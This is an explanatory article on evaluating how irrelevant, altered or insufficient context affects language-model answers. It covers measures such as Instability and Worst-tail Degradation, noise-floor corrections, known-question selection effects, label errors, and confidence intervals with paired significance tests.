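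The questions came from four datasets: MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice exam questions), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level multiple-choice science questions), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) and SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions). Zhang and colleagues used 500 questions from each dataset except GPQA-Diamond, which had only 190 suitable ones.

Eight models answered each question 20 times without context and 20 times with it, twice for each of the ten contexts. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, graded all of the roughly 540,000 responses. The tested models used no step-by-step reasoning, or as little as their settings allowed.

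Repeated attempts give each question a score between 0 and 1, in place of a simple right or wrong. Let $s_{i0}$ be the probability that the model answers question $i$ correctly without context, and $s_{ij}$ the probability with context $j$. With $M$ contexts, the average change for that question is

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} s_{ij} - s_{i0}.$$

The change in accuracy is the mean of $\Delta_i$ over all $N$ questions. Zhang and colleagues add two other measures. Instability is the mean size of the change, whatever its direction:

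$$\mathcal{I} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i|.$$

Worst-tail Degradation is the mean drop among the questions that suffered most. To calculate it, sort the changes from the largest drop to the largest gain, $\Delta_{(1)} \le \Delta_{(2)} \le \dots \le \Delta_{(N)}$, and take the worst $K$ percent, which is $m = \lceil KN/100 \rceil$ questions:

$$\mathcal{W}_K = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{\ell=1}^{m} \Delta_{(\ell)}.$$

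Zhang and colleagues set $K$ to 10, so this is the average drop in the worst tenth. Here is a constructed set of ten questions, each with 20 attempts per condition.

| Question | Right without context | Right with context | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 8 | −0.60 |
| 2 | 10 | 16 | +0.30 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | +0.20 |
| 4 | 18 | 16 | −0.10 |
| 5 | 14 | 17 | +0.15 |
| 6, 7 and 8 | 20 each | 20 each | 0 |
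| 9 and 10 | 0 each | 0 each | 0 |

The model is right in 126 of 200 attempts without context and 125 with it, so accuracy falls from 63.0% to 62.5%. The absolute changes in accuracy on each question add up to 1.35, and dividing by the ten questions gives an Instability of 13.5 points. The worst tenth is just question 1, where accuracy falls by 60 points, so Worst-tail Degradation is 60 points.

If context lowered accuracy on every question by the same amount, Instability would equal the overall drop in accuracy. Any Instability beyond that drop comes from gains on some questions that offset losses on others. Instability can also hide cancellation within a single question, because $\Delta_i$ is an average over contexts. If five of the ten contexts helped with a question and the other five hurt equally, the question would count as unchanged.

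### Small average changes, large individual ones

The table gives some of the results after a correction for random variation. Accuracy is a percentage and the other columns are in points.

| Model | Dataset | Accuracy without context | Change | Instability | Worst-tail Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | MMLU-Pro | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | MMLU-Pro | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
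| GPT-4.1 | MMLU-Pro | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | GPQA-Diamond | 50.7 | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPQA-Diamond | 57.2 | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | SimpleQA Verified | 41.8 | −5.9 | 6.9 | 27.4 |

GPT-4.1's overall accuracy on MMLU-Pro didn't change, but its chance of answering correctly fell by about 20 points on the worst-affected tenth of the questions. Mistral Large 3's average on GPQA-Diamond fell by only 3 points, but it fell by more than 50 points on the worst-affected tenth.

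The gains and losses don't always cancel. Most of DeepSeek's Instability on SimpleQA Verified is a general decline, which the accuracy score already shows. Gemini mostly improved on GPQA-Diamond, although nothing in the nonsense text could have helped it.

Results on most questions changed little. The tenth of questions that improved most and the tenth that declined most accounted for 88.3% of the total change. In one MMLU-Pro example, GPT-5.4 correctly worked out 22 / 2 + 9 without context, but with context it added 11 and 9 to get 19. In another, it had to choose which of several vowels has no vertical axis of symmetry. It chose Z, which isn't a vowel, without context and correctly chose E with context.

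### Subtracting the noise

Both measures are above zero even if context has no effect. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly in both conditions. In 20 attempts at a question in each condition, it might get 12 right without context and 9 with it, then 8 and 11 on the next question. Gains and drops cancel in the average change, which would be close to zero, but Instability ignores their sign and would average about 12.5 points. Worst-tail Degradation would be even higher because it includes only the questions where chance produced the largest drops.

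To estimate how much of each measure is noise, Zhang and colleagues simulated an experiment in which context has no effect. For each question, they drew eleven sets of results from the 20 real responses without context. One set represented the condition without context and the other ten represented the contexts, so any difference between them is due to chance. They calculated both measures in each of 1,000 simulations and subtracted each measure's average (the noise floor) from its observed value. These are two of the results, with 95% confidence intervals for the observed values.

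| Model and dataset | Measure | Observed | Noise floor | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, MMLU-Pro | Instability | 6.7 (5.5 to 8.2) | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| | Worst-tail Degradation | 36.8 (28.8 to 44.8) | 10.6 | 26.2 |
| Mistral Large 3, GPQA-Diamond | Instability | 13.9 (10.6 to 17.3) | 2.6 | 11.3 |
| | Worst-tail Degradation | 65.3 (49.1 to 79.1) | 12.1 | 53.2 |

The floor sometimes accounts for most of the observed value. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, Instability on GPQA-Diamond fell from 6.6 points to 1.2 after the correction. Without the correction, the model would have looked about as unstable as GPT-5.4 does on MMLU-Pro.

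Zhang and colleagues caution that the subtraction doesn't give an unbiased estimate of the effect of context. It can remove too much, because noise doesn't inflate every change equally. If the true drop on a question is 60 points, chance might make it look like 50 or 70, but these errors average out, so there is no inflation to remove. It can also remove too little, because the floor comes only from responses without context. It therefore misses any extra randomness that context causes, for example on a question the model always gets right without context. The correction also doesn't show which questions really changed.

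A second check of Worst-tail Degradation used half of the attempts to pick the worst tenth of questions and the other half to measure the drop. A question that landed in the worst tenth by bad luck should then recover in the second half. The measured drop was 29.0 points for GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro and 61.7 for Mistral Large 3 on GPQA-Diamond, both larger than after subtraction. The split method gave a larger drop than subtraction in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and dataset. It tends to understate the drop, because noise in the first half keeps it from picking exactly the right questions. The published figures for the worst tenth are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

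For models that run on their own computers, Zhang and colleagues used a simpler method. They read off the probability that the model assigned to the correct option of a multiple-choice question, which needs no repeated attempts and leaves no sampling noise to subtract. They used it to compare the base version of Gemma 4 12B with the version that Google trained further to follow instructions. Accuracy without context rose from 58.5% to 78.5%, and the average change due to context shrank from −0.5 to −0.1 points. But the drop in the worst tenth grew from 24.5 to 40.7 points, which a developer who watched only the averages would have missed.

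### What makes answers less stable

Reasoning before answering helps a lot. When Zhang and colleagues raised GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from none to low, Instability and Worst-tail Degradation both fell sharply on MMLU-Pro. Going from medium to high did not reduce Worst-tail Degradation any further. Asking GPT-4.1 to think step by step also cut its Instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3 points and its Worst-tail Degradation from 19.7 to 6.4. The gains were smaller on SimpleQA Verified, where Worst-tail Degradation fell from 11.8 to 7.6, perhaps because reasoning can fix an arithmetic slip more easily than a wrongly remembered fact. The main results therefore probably overstate the problem for people who use these models with reasoning switched on.

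Longer contexts generally did more damage, but even ten tokens of nonsense had a noticeable effect. For GPT-5.5, the drop in the worst tenth stopped growing after 100 tokens, while for GPT-5.4 it kept growing up to 10,000. Length also changed which questions were affected. For GPT-5.4, the changes with 10 tokens had a correlation of 0.59 with the changes at 100 tokens, but only 0.08 with those at 10,000. Results from short passages may therefore poorly predict which answers will fail with long ones.

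More natural contexts caused instability too. Zhang and colleagues tried random real words, random web pages and earlier conversations about other questions. The conversations produced the highest Instability, possibly because they look most like the task itself. The affected questions overlapped only partly between types of context, with an average correlation of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro.

Different models had trouble with different questions. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between two models' changes averaged 0.00. When Zhang and colleagues split one model's attempts in half, the two halves agreed fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.73, so the lack of correlation between models isn't just noise hiding a shared pattern. Removing the questions that one model had trouble with would therefore do little to make a test safer for another.

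Answers tended to change more on questions where the model was unsure without context, as measured by how often its 20 attempts disagreed. Ambiguous wording didn't predict which answers would change. The correlation between uncertainty and the size of the change was strong at first, partly because both were calculated from the same attempts. It fell to 0.21 when each was calculated from separate attempts. Uncertainty also didn't predict whether context would help or hurt. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) reports a related pattern when multiple-choice options are reordered. The changed answers were concentrated on questions where the model gave its two leading options similar probabilities.

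### Why a weak model can look stable

A model that gets nearly everything wrong has few right answers to lose. GPT-4.1 scored only 3.8% on Humanity's Last Exam without context. Its Instability was 1.0 points and its Worst-tail Degradation 5.4, both far lower than on MMLU-Pro. Zhang and colleagues warn that values this low may occur because accuracy had little room to fall, not because the model is robust. Flip rates have the same weakness, since a question that always gets the same wrong answer never flips.

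If accuracy without context is $A$ percent, the average drop in the worst tenth can't exceed $10A$ points, because accuracy on the whole test can fall by at most $A$ points. This limit is 38 points for GPT-4.1 on Humanity's Last Exam, but it has no effect on MMLU-Pro, where the model scored 78.0%.

GPT-5.5's result on SimpleQA Verified is better evidence of stability. Its accuracy without context was 50.0%, so it could have risen or fallen substantially, but its Instability was 2.4 points and its Worst-tail Degradation was 11.0. Grok 4.20, run without reasoning, scored only 19.5% and still had higher values on both, at 4.7 and 20.7.

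A distraction rate avoids part of this problem because it divides the losses by the number of answers that were initially right. But GPT-4.1's 3.8% on 500 questions is only 19 right answers, so a few flips would change the rate substantially.

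## Differences between groups of questions within one condition

Researchers who score each condition separately can still miss a failure, because the questions within a condition differ. For example, a model might give the passage's answer on 60% of questions with altered passages, but on 95% of the half whose answers it never learned in training and only 25% of the half whose answers it did learn. A company that puts corrections in its documents depends on the second half, because only facts the model has learned can need correcting. The 60% average would look tolerable to that company, but it should judge the model by the 25%.

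### Known and unknown questions

In 2024, Shaier and colleagues scored known and unknown questions separately. They told the two apart by first asking each model every question without a passage, and then added passages. For multiple choice, they fine-tuned six small models, BERT and five of its relatives, on SciQ (school science) and MedMCQA (medicine). For open answers, they used GPT-3.5, GPT-4, BART and two sizes of T5 on SQuAD and AdversarialQA. Most of these models are now out of use.

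In one condition, which is not among the usual four, they attached a distractor (a string of unrelated words) to the relevant passage. For the multiple-choice models, software searched for the words that most reduced the probability of the correct option, so these scores reflect a deliberate attack rather than ordinary irrelevant text. The table shows SciQ results in percent, with known questions before the slash and unknown ones after it.

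| Model | Share known | Relevant | Relevant plus distractor | Altered | Irrelevant: same answer as with no passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longformer | 55.4 | 99.5 / 98.4 | 71.4 / 61.5 | 66.3 / 71.4 | 81.4 / 68.4 |
| BERT | 52.7 | 97.4 / 95.2 | 56.5 / 46.3 | 63.1 / 69.7 | 82.8 / 73.8 |
| ALBERT | 45.3 | 99.2 / 97.1 | 55.0 / 43.7 | 69.4 / 74.6 | 80.5 / 71.4 |
| BigBird | 56.4 | 99.1 / 96.6 | 36.7 / 23.6 | 75.2 / 78.6 | 78.9 / 60.4 |
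| RoBERTa | 51.9 | 99.5 / 96.7 | 20.0 / 9.0 | 73.4 / 77.9 | 76.6 / 65.1 |
| DistilBERT | 49.6 | 97.4 / 94.8 | 4.0 / 4.0 | 73.0 / 76.5 | 67.9 / 61.7 |

On known questions, DistilBERT's score falls from 97.4% to 4.0% when the distractor is added, yet it scores 73.0% on altered passages, more than BERT or Longformer. The three models whose scores drop most with distractors also score highest on altered passages. Shaier and colleagues suggest that such models attend to everything in the context, which helps when the passage contradicts their training and hurts when part of it is irrelevant. With only six models, the evidence for this is weak. The researchers used a copy of DistilBERT to write the replacement answers in the altered passages, which may have given the fine-tuned DistilBERT a small advantage.

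The split is also useful as a control. With altered passages, the six models score 24 to 34 points lower than with the originals on known questions, but they also lose 18 to 27 points on unknown questions, where they had not given the true answer to begin with. Most of the fall must therefore have some other cause, such as clumsy replacements in the text or a memorised wrong answer. Knowing the true answer seems to account for only the extra 6 to 9 points on known questions.

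The last column measures agreement with the model's answer without a passage, not accuracy. For known questions the two are the same, because the model's earlier answer was right. For unknown questions, a high score means the model often repeated its wrong answer. DistilBERT did so 61.7% of the time, so it was right on at most 38.3% of these questions. Its accuracy over all questions with irrelevant passages could be anywhere from about 34% to 53%. It scored 49.6% with no passage, so a reader can't tell whether the irrelevant passages lowered its accuracy.

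For open answers, the gap between the groups looks much larger. GPT-4 averaged 8.0% on AdversarialQA with relevant passages, which covers 58.4% on known questions and 4.8% on unknown ones. The average is close to the lower figure because only 5.9% of the questions were known. (An equal-weight average of the two groups would be 31.6%. Shaier and colleagues use equal weights for their multiple-choice results and pool the questions for the open ones, under the same column heading.)

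However, the known groups in these tests are very small, and Shaier and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from them. GPT-3.5's known group in AdversarialQA was 0.2% of the questions, or two in a thousand. Its scores on that group were 50.0%, 0.0% and 50.0% in three conditions, a swing one would expect with so few questions.

Part of the gap between 58.4% and 4.8% may also reflect wording rather than knowledge. Under exact match, a question counts as known only if the model's answer is correct and worded exactly like the reference. GPT-4 knew 8.7% of SQuAD by this standard, although two annotators judged that 69 of 100 SQuAD questions could be answered without the passage. The "known" group probably consists of questions that GPT-4 tends to answer in a word or two, and it would score higher on those under exact match in any condition.

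Shaier and colleagues ran three older T5 models on Natural Questions, and these results are a somewhat firmer example because the known groups were larger. For one model, the known group was 16.9% of the questions. With relevant passages, the model scored 84.5% on that group and 21.3% on the rest, for an average of 32.0%.

### Every model has its own known questions

Comparing models on their known questions usually means comparing them on different sets of questions. Known questions made up 56.4% of SciQ for BigBird and 45.3% for ALBERT, so at least 19% of BigBird's known questions were not in ALBERT's group.

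Scoring each model only on the questions it knows can make a more knowledgeable model look worse. Suppose a test has 500 easy questions and 500 hard ones. Model A knows 400 easy questions and no hard ones, while model B knows the same 400 and also 300 hard ones. When researchers add irrelevant passages, both models keep 90% of their right answers on easy questions, and B keeps 60% on hard ones. A's score on known questions is 90% and B's is 77%. B appears easier to distract, although it did as well as A on the easy questions and also got 180 hard questions right.

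One solution, which Li and colleagues used for their altered passages, is to keep only the questions that every model knows. This gives all the models the same test, but it covers only well-known facts. Li and colleagues call these "head questions" and expect memorised answers to be hardest to override on them. Models can probably also resist an irrelevant passage most easily on these questions. The scores therefore don't apply to obscure facts, where many people would want a search engine.

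For CounterFact, Hagström and colleagues chose facts that one model, Pythia 6.9B, had memorised, and tested all eleven models on them. Each of the other models had memorised at least 70% of these facts. This keeps the questions identical across models without shrinking the test, but for the weakest models, up to three in ten "conflicts" may involve a fact the model never learned.

### Lucky guesses

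A model can also get a question right by luck, and Shaier and colleagues acknowledge that guesses may have enlarged their known groups. With four options, this matters a lot. If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses at random among $m$ options on the rest, its accuracy without a passage is

$$A = k + \frac{1-k}{m}.$$

On MedMCQA, Longformer had the highest accuracy without a passage, 32.3%. With $m = 4$, this gives $k \approx 9.7\%$, so about 70% of Longformer's "known" questions would be lucky guesses. ALBERT scored 22.7%, which is below chance, so its "known" group might consist entirely of lucky guesses.

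Now add a passage that doesn't affect what the model knows but makes it guess afresh. By definition, accuracy on the known group was 100% without the passage. It is now

$$R = \frac{k + (1-k)/m^2}{A}.$$

For the six models on SciQ, this formula gives values from 70% to 81%, and their actual scores on known questions with irrelevant passages ran from 68% to 83%. Only DistilBERT scored clearly lower than guessing would predict, at 67.9% against 74.6%. For RoBERTa, the formula gives 76.8% and the actual score was 76.6%, so its whole fall from 100% on known questions could come from how the researchers picked the questions rather than from harm done by the irrelevant text. The formula is crude, because real models can often rule out an option or two, but it shows how large the selection effect can be. Guessing could also largely explain some of Havaldar and Santus's distraction rates.

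With altered passages, lucky guesses push the score the other way. When a model has only guessed the original answer, it has no memorised answer to compete with the passage, so it should be more likely to give the passage's answer. Many lucky guesses in the known group would therefore make a model that tends to repeat its memorised answers look more likely to follow corrections than it is.

Researchers can reduce this problem in several ways. To discourage guessing, Li and colleagues included questions that the model usually got wrong among the worked examples in their prompts, with "I don't know" or a question mark as the answer. Researchers could also ask each question several times without a passage, with the options in a different order each time, and call it known only if the model is always right. Or they could use one run without passages to pick the known group and a second as the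 baseline. If accuracy on that group falls to 77% in the second run, passages can't have caused the drop, because neither run included any.

*ERA* (2026), a method for training models to abstain at the right times, combines this split with the quality of the passage. It sorts questions into four groups by whether the model knows the answer and whether the retrieved text supports it. If the model knows the answer but the text is bad, the method rewards the true answer and penalises both an error taken from the text and "I don't know". If the model doesn't know the answer but the text is good, the method penalises errors whether they come from misreading the text or from training. A single score for "irrelevant passages" would mix known questions, which the model should answer, with questions that neither the model's knowledge nor the text can answer.

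### Passages that contain enough information

Passages in the same condition can also differ in how much of the answer they contain. Joren et al. (2024; ICLR 2025) separate sufficient contexts, which support some plausible answer, from insufficient ones. This test doesn't require the reference answer, so it also works on a live system where nobody knows the right answer yet.

Context is sufficient only if the reader does not have to supply a missing link, though the facts can be spread over several passages. If the question is which country Ali lives in and the text only places Ali in Paris, the context is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, the context becomes sufficient.

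The automatic rater was Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example. It was right 93% of the time, compared with 81% for checking whether the text contained the reference answer. That check is fairly good for something so simple, but it would put nearly one case in five in the wrong group.

Joren and colleagues then applied the rater to three datasets. The rater classified the context as insufficient for about 56% of the questions in the HotpotQA development set, and for about the same share in Musique. Even in FreshQA, whose builders chose web pages by hand to support each answer, 22.6% of questions had insufficient context. The share was under 12% in HotpotQA's training set, so a developer who trains on that set and tests on the development set unintentionally tests on a different mix of passages.

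The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with sufficient context before the slash and insufficient context after it. Another language model graded the answers.

| Model | FreshQA | Musique | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.1 / 41.2 | 83.4 / 49.5 | 67.5 / 49.4 |
| GPT-4o | 89.1 / 44.1 | 83.4 / 61.4 | 71.9 / 59.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.1 / 33.3 | 74.0 / 40.4 | 66.7 / 38.3 |
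| Gemma 2 27B | 27.5 / 6.9 | 23.3 / 10.1 | 64.1 / 37.9 |

These results contain a case of Simpson's paradox. Claude did slightly better on Musique than on FreshQA in both groups, but when the groups are pooled in the proportions the rater found, it scores about 64% on FreshQA and 55% on Musique. This difference comes entirely from how many passages lacked the information, though someone who saw only the totals would think Musique's questions were harder for Claude.

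Joren and colleagues report that the three larger models were right surprisingly often with insufficient context, 35–62% of the time, which roughly matches the table. Much of this is parametric knowledge, but the models were still right surprisingly often after the researchers removed questions that a model could answer without any context. Some questions have a yes-or-no answer, so a guess is right half the time. Others require the model to combine a fact in the context with one it has to infer. For example, one question is who first voiced the character whose series includes the game Mickey's Safari in Letterland. The context includes the fact that Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse, but the model has to infer that the game belongs to the Mickey Mouse series.

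A model can still answer some questions correctly when the rater finds the context insufficient, so a system that always abstained in those cases would lose many correct answers. When Joren and colleagues combined the rater's label with the model's confidence, the share of correct answers among those the model gave rose by 2–10%.

How often a model answers correctly with insufficient context also depends heavily on the test. People labelled 115 difficult questions to test the rater. On the 52 of these with insufficient context, five models answered only 8% to 23% correctly.

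A passage that doesn't help answer a question can still make a model less likely to abstain. When Joren and colleagues added retrieved text, the abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o, and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemini had abstained on every question without context, so all its wrong answers with context were new. These figures combine sufficient and insufficient context, and models should abstain less when the context is sufficient, so the figures don't show how much of the drop was harmful.

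The human-labelled questions give a clearer view of wrong answers:

| Model | Wrong with sufficient context | Wrong with insufficient context | Abstained with insufficient context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 19.2% | 73.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

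Claude had the lowest rate of wrong answers when the context was sufficient and one of the highest when it wasn't, while GPT-4o's rate hardly changed. Averaged over both groups, the two models would look fairly close, with about 18% wrong for Claude and 14% for GPT-4o. The two groups contain different questions, so the gap between the columns may be partly due to harder questions as well as poorer context.

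Later studies found both kinds of error. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), a test in Japanese and English, reports that many models invented plausible details to fill gaps in the evidence, and that some also abstained when the information was sufficient. It found that models differed widely in this over-abstention, and it cites an earlier study in which Claude was the most prone to it. Claude also abstained most often on the human-labelled questions above that had sufficient context, at 11.1%, while no other model exceeded 4.8%.

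Other researchers object that two groups are too few. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) notes that Joren and colleagues use binary labels, and tests questions that the context covers only in part. The right response to such a question is to answer some parts and abstain on others, which a single correct-or-incorrect mark cannot capture. The paper also describes a 2026 benchmark by Zhang and Wu that grades evidence in five levels, including partial support that still lets a reader infer the answer. A binary scheme has to put those passages in one group or the other, and both groups' scores depend on that choice.

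### Random and same-topic passages

The irrelevant condition also needs to be split, into the random passages that Li and colleagues call easy and the same-topic passages that they call hard. They claim that hard passages interfere more with models, but they report no scores comparing the two kinds, because their robustness test uses only hard passages.

The results of Hagström and colleagues are weaker support than they first appear, because they mix the effect of the passage with the effect of the question. GPT-4.1 kept its original answer 96.0% of the time when given CounterFact's random facts and 52.2% of the time when given the same-page paragraphs of Natural Questions. But the researchers had picked the CounterFact items because a much smaller model had memorised them, and a model is less likely to change its answer when its confidence is high.

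They also asked six models directly whether each passage was relevant. The models recognised at least 99% of the random facts as irrelevant, but only 26% to 59% of the same-page paragraphs. GPT-4.1 recognised 47% of those paragraphs, and the best result came from a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. This measurement is more informative because a model can judge relevance without having memorised the answer, so prior knowledge affects the results less, although the datasets still differ.

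Yoran and colleagues, however, found that random passages lowered Llama-2-13B's scores more than low-ranked search results did, on all five datasets. This is probably because low-ranked results sometimes contain part of the answer. Passages on the right topic are also more likely than random ones to mislead the model, so which effect is larger will depend on how carefully the researchers removed passages that help.

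Two papers that report a score for "irrelevant passages" may have tested different skills. Shaier and colleagues drew five random passages for each question, while the SQuAD 2.0 passages that Li and colleagues used are all on topic. A good score with random passages is weak evidence of how well a system will work with a search engine, because the irrelevant passages a search engine returns are mostly on topic.

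### Checking the labels

All of these splits rely on labels, and some of the labels are wrong. Hagström and colleagues checked the passages they had labeled irrelevant for Natural Questions. In 244 cases (14%), at least five of nine models switched to the correct answer after reading the passage, which is unlikely to happen by accident. The researchers had assumed that a paragraph didn't contain the answer unless the dataset's annotators had marked it, but annotators sometimes miss paragraphs that do.

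Not all 244 passages are mislabelled, however. For a question about the name of the Grim Reaper's weapon, one passage was just the page heading "Scythe", which contains the right word but no evidence that it answers the question. The check can also miss mislabelled passages. If most models already answered correctly without the passage, they could not switch to the correct answer, and if a passage was hard to read, few models would have found the answer in it.

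Such errors distort the score in a way that depends on the answer key. Let $e$ be the share of mislabelled passages, $s$ the score on passages that really are irrelevant and $t$ the score on the mislabelled ones. The published score is

$$S = (1-e)\,s + e\,t.$$

Hagström and colleagues' fallback key gives a zero to a model that reads a mislabelled passage and corrects its earlier answer. If all 244 passages were mislabelled and GPT-4.1 switched its answer on every one, its published 52.2 would correspond to about 61 on truly irrelevant passages. Models that read well lose the most points. A technique that made a model ignore every passage would gain points on the mislabelled items.

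If the key requires the true answer, the same mistake raises the score. When $e$ is 14%, a model that correctly answers 50% of questions with truly irrelevant passages and 80% of questions with mislabelled passages would score 54%, so it would look harder to distract than it is.

The share of bad labels can also change with the system under test. Tests of conversational question answering often treat a context as unanswerable if it contains none of the documents that annotators marked as relevant. In *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, Kochergin and Konovalov (2026) examined this shortcut with four search methods, using language models to label each context by its content. The answer appeared in 28% of the supposedly unanswerable contexts with the weakest search method and 72% with the strongest, because a good search engine finds useful documents that the annotators never saw.

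They then checked these labels using a small model, Qwen3-4B. It answered 62–67% of the questions correctly when the new labels marked the context as containing the answer, 23–30% when they didn't, and 1% with no documents, so the labels seem to reflect a real difference between the contexts. Under the shortcut, a system with a better search engine would lose more points for correct answers. The shortcut also made a detector that uses only the search engine's score, and not the documents, look like the best way to detect insufficient context.

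A human check of a sample can catch much of this. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) includes a condition with partly degraded passages that should still be good enough to answer from. An audit of 200 of these passages found 96% sufficient or borderline and 4% insufficient. A model that sensibly abstained on that 4% would lose points. The share of doubtful labels could be higher than 4%, because the 96% includes borderline passages.

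## How certain a difference between conditions is

Splitting results by condition, and then by groups of questions, leaves fewer questions behind each score, so chance affects it more. A low score might reflect a collapse in performance or just an unlucky set of questions. *Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) points out that papers typically report accuracy and F1 as single numbers with no measure of uncertainty, so readers often can't tell which explanation is right.

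### The margin around a score

The standard error measures how far a score typically strays from its true value by chance. If a model gets a share $p$ of $n$ independent questions right, it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score. If researchers drew many sets of questions and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true score. For two independent scores, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}$.

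The table shows the results of these formulas for the two T5-11B models that Aharoni and colleagues trained to give a single answer. Only one of the models was trained with altered passages. Each score comes from 1,365 questions.

| Condition | Trained without altered passages | Trained with altered passages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 27.69 ± 2.4 | 99.34 ± 0.4 | 71.65 ± 2.4 |
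| Relevant | 80.81 ± 2.1 | 78.32 ± 2.2 | 2.49 ± 3.0 |

The gap with irrelevant passages is 58 standard errors wide, so chance can't explain it. With relevant passages, the interval for the gap runs from −0.5 to 5.5 points, which includes zero, so these totals don't establish that training on altered passages made the model worse at using relevant ones.

The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so having a quarter as many questions doubles it. For a score near 50%, it is about ±10 points with 100 questions and ±20 with 25.

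These margins assume the questions are a random sample from a larger pool of similar ones. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 announcement from the US standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the test's own questions) from generalized accuracy (performance on all questions like them). The formula above suits generalized accuracy and gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. Someone choosing a model for future users presumably cares about generalized accuracy. Neither interval accounts for errors from mislabelled passages or a biased grader, and adding questions won't fix them.

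### Scores near 0% and 100%

Both T5 models scored 100% without a passage, so the formula gives a margin of zero, as if the models could never fail. The rule of three is a simple alternative. If an event never happens in $n$ independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, which comes from solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ for $p$. With no failures in 1,365 questions, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.2%.

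The ordinary formula also works poorly for small groups. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of tests with known true scores. With 100 questions, supposedly 95% intervals contained the true score 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

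Suppose a model gets 3 of 17 questions right, or 17.6%. The ordinary 95% confidence interval runs from −0.5% to 35.8%, although no score can be negative. The Wilson interval runs from 6% to 41%.

Token F1 is an average of scores between 0 and 1, so its standard error is their standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{n}$. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, notes that the report on Meta's Llama 3 models instead used the formula for right-or-wrong scores, which tends to make the intervals too wide. The classifier F1 for abstention isn't an average over questions, so neither formula applies. For it, Bowyer and colleagues found that Bayesian intervals were reliable, while intervals from resampling the data were too narrow.

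### Comparing the same questions

When every condition uses the same questions, the scores aren't independent. A hard question tends to lower both, and subtracting one result from the other removes much of that shared variation. Miller therefore recommends calculating the difference on each question and then the standard error of those differences. For right-or-wrong answers, with $b$ losses and $c$ gains among $N$ questions, this is approximately

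$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{N}}.$$

In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, an irrelevant passage turned 100 right answers wrong and 95 wrong answers right. The paired standard error is 1.4 points, so the change in accuracy is −0.5 ± 2.7 points. Treating the two scores as independent would give ±4.0 points.

McNemar's test asks whether losses and gains are equally likely. It uses only the flipped questions because, as *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) explains, the others carry no information about a difference. The statistic is

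$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(|100-95|-1)^2}{195} \approx 0.08.$$

The corresponding p-value is about 0.77, meaning that a split at least this uneven would occur about 77% of the time if losses and gains were equally likely. The test only detects a net loss or gain, so the passages may still have changed many individual answers.

With few flips, researchers can use an exact version of the test, which treats each flip as equally likely to be a gain or a loss. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses it when there are fewer than 25 flips. Five losses and no gains give a p-value of 0.06, and six losses give 0.03. With fewer than six flips, no result can reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

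A paired test exposed a bug in an earlier version of Fasolino's tampering study. In a condition that supposedly had no altered passages, the model answered 115 of 147 questions correctly in one arm and 102 in the other. If the arms are treated as independent, the gap is 8.8 ± 10.0 points, which looks like random variation. But the model answered 14 questions correctly only in the first arm and one only in the second, which gives an exact p-value of 0.001. A reviewer considered this too lopsided for random variation and asked for an explanation. The software could never request zero altered passages, so the "clean" condition contained one. After the fix, the scores were 115 and 114, and only one question had a different result between arms.

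A paired test could also change the conclusion about the T5 models. Their gap of 2.49 points with relevant passages is a net difference of 34 questions out of 1,365. The gap would be significant under McNemar's test if only one of the models was right on fewer than about 280 questions. For independent models with these scores, that number would be about 440, but these two share most of their training, so it might well be below 280. The published totals don't include this number, so we can't tell from them whether the gap is significant under the paired test.

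Checking whether two intervals overlap is not enough to judge a difference between conditions. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports margins of 15 to 25 points on individual scores, so it recommends relying on paired comparisons.

### Repeats and related questions

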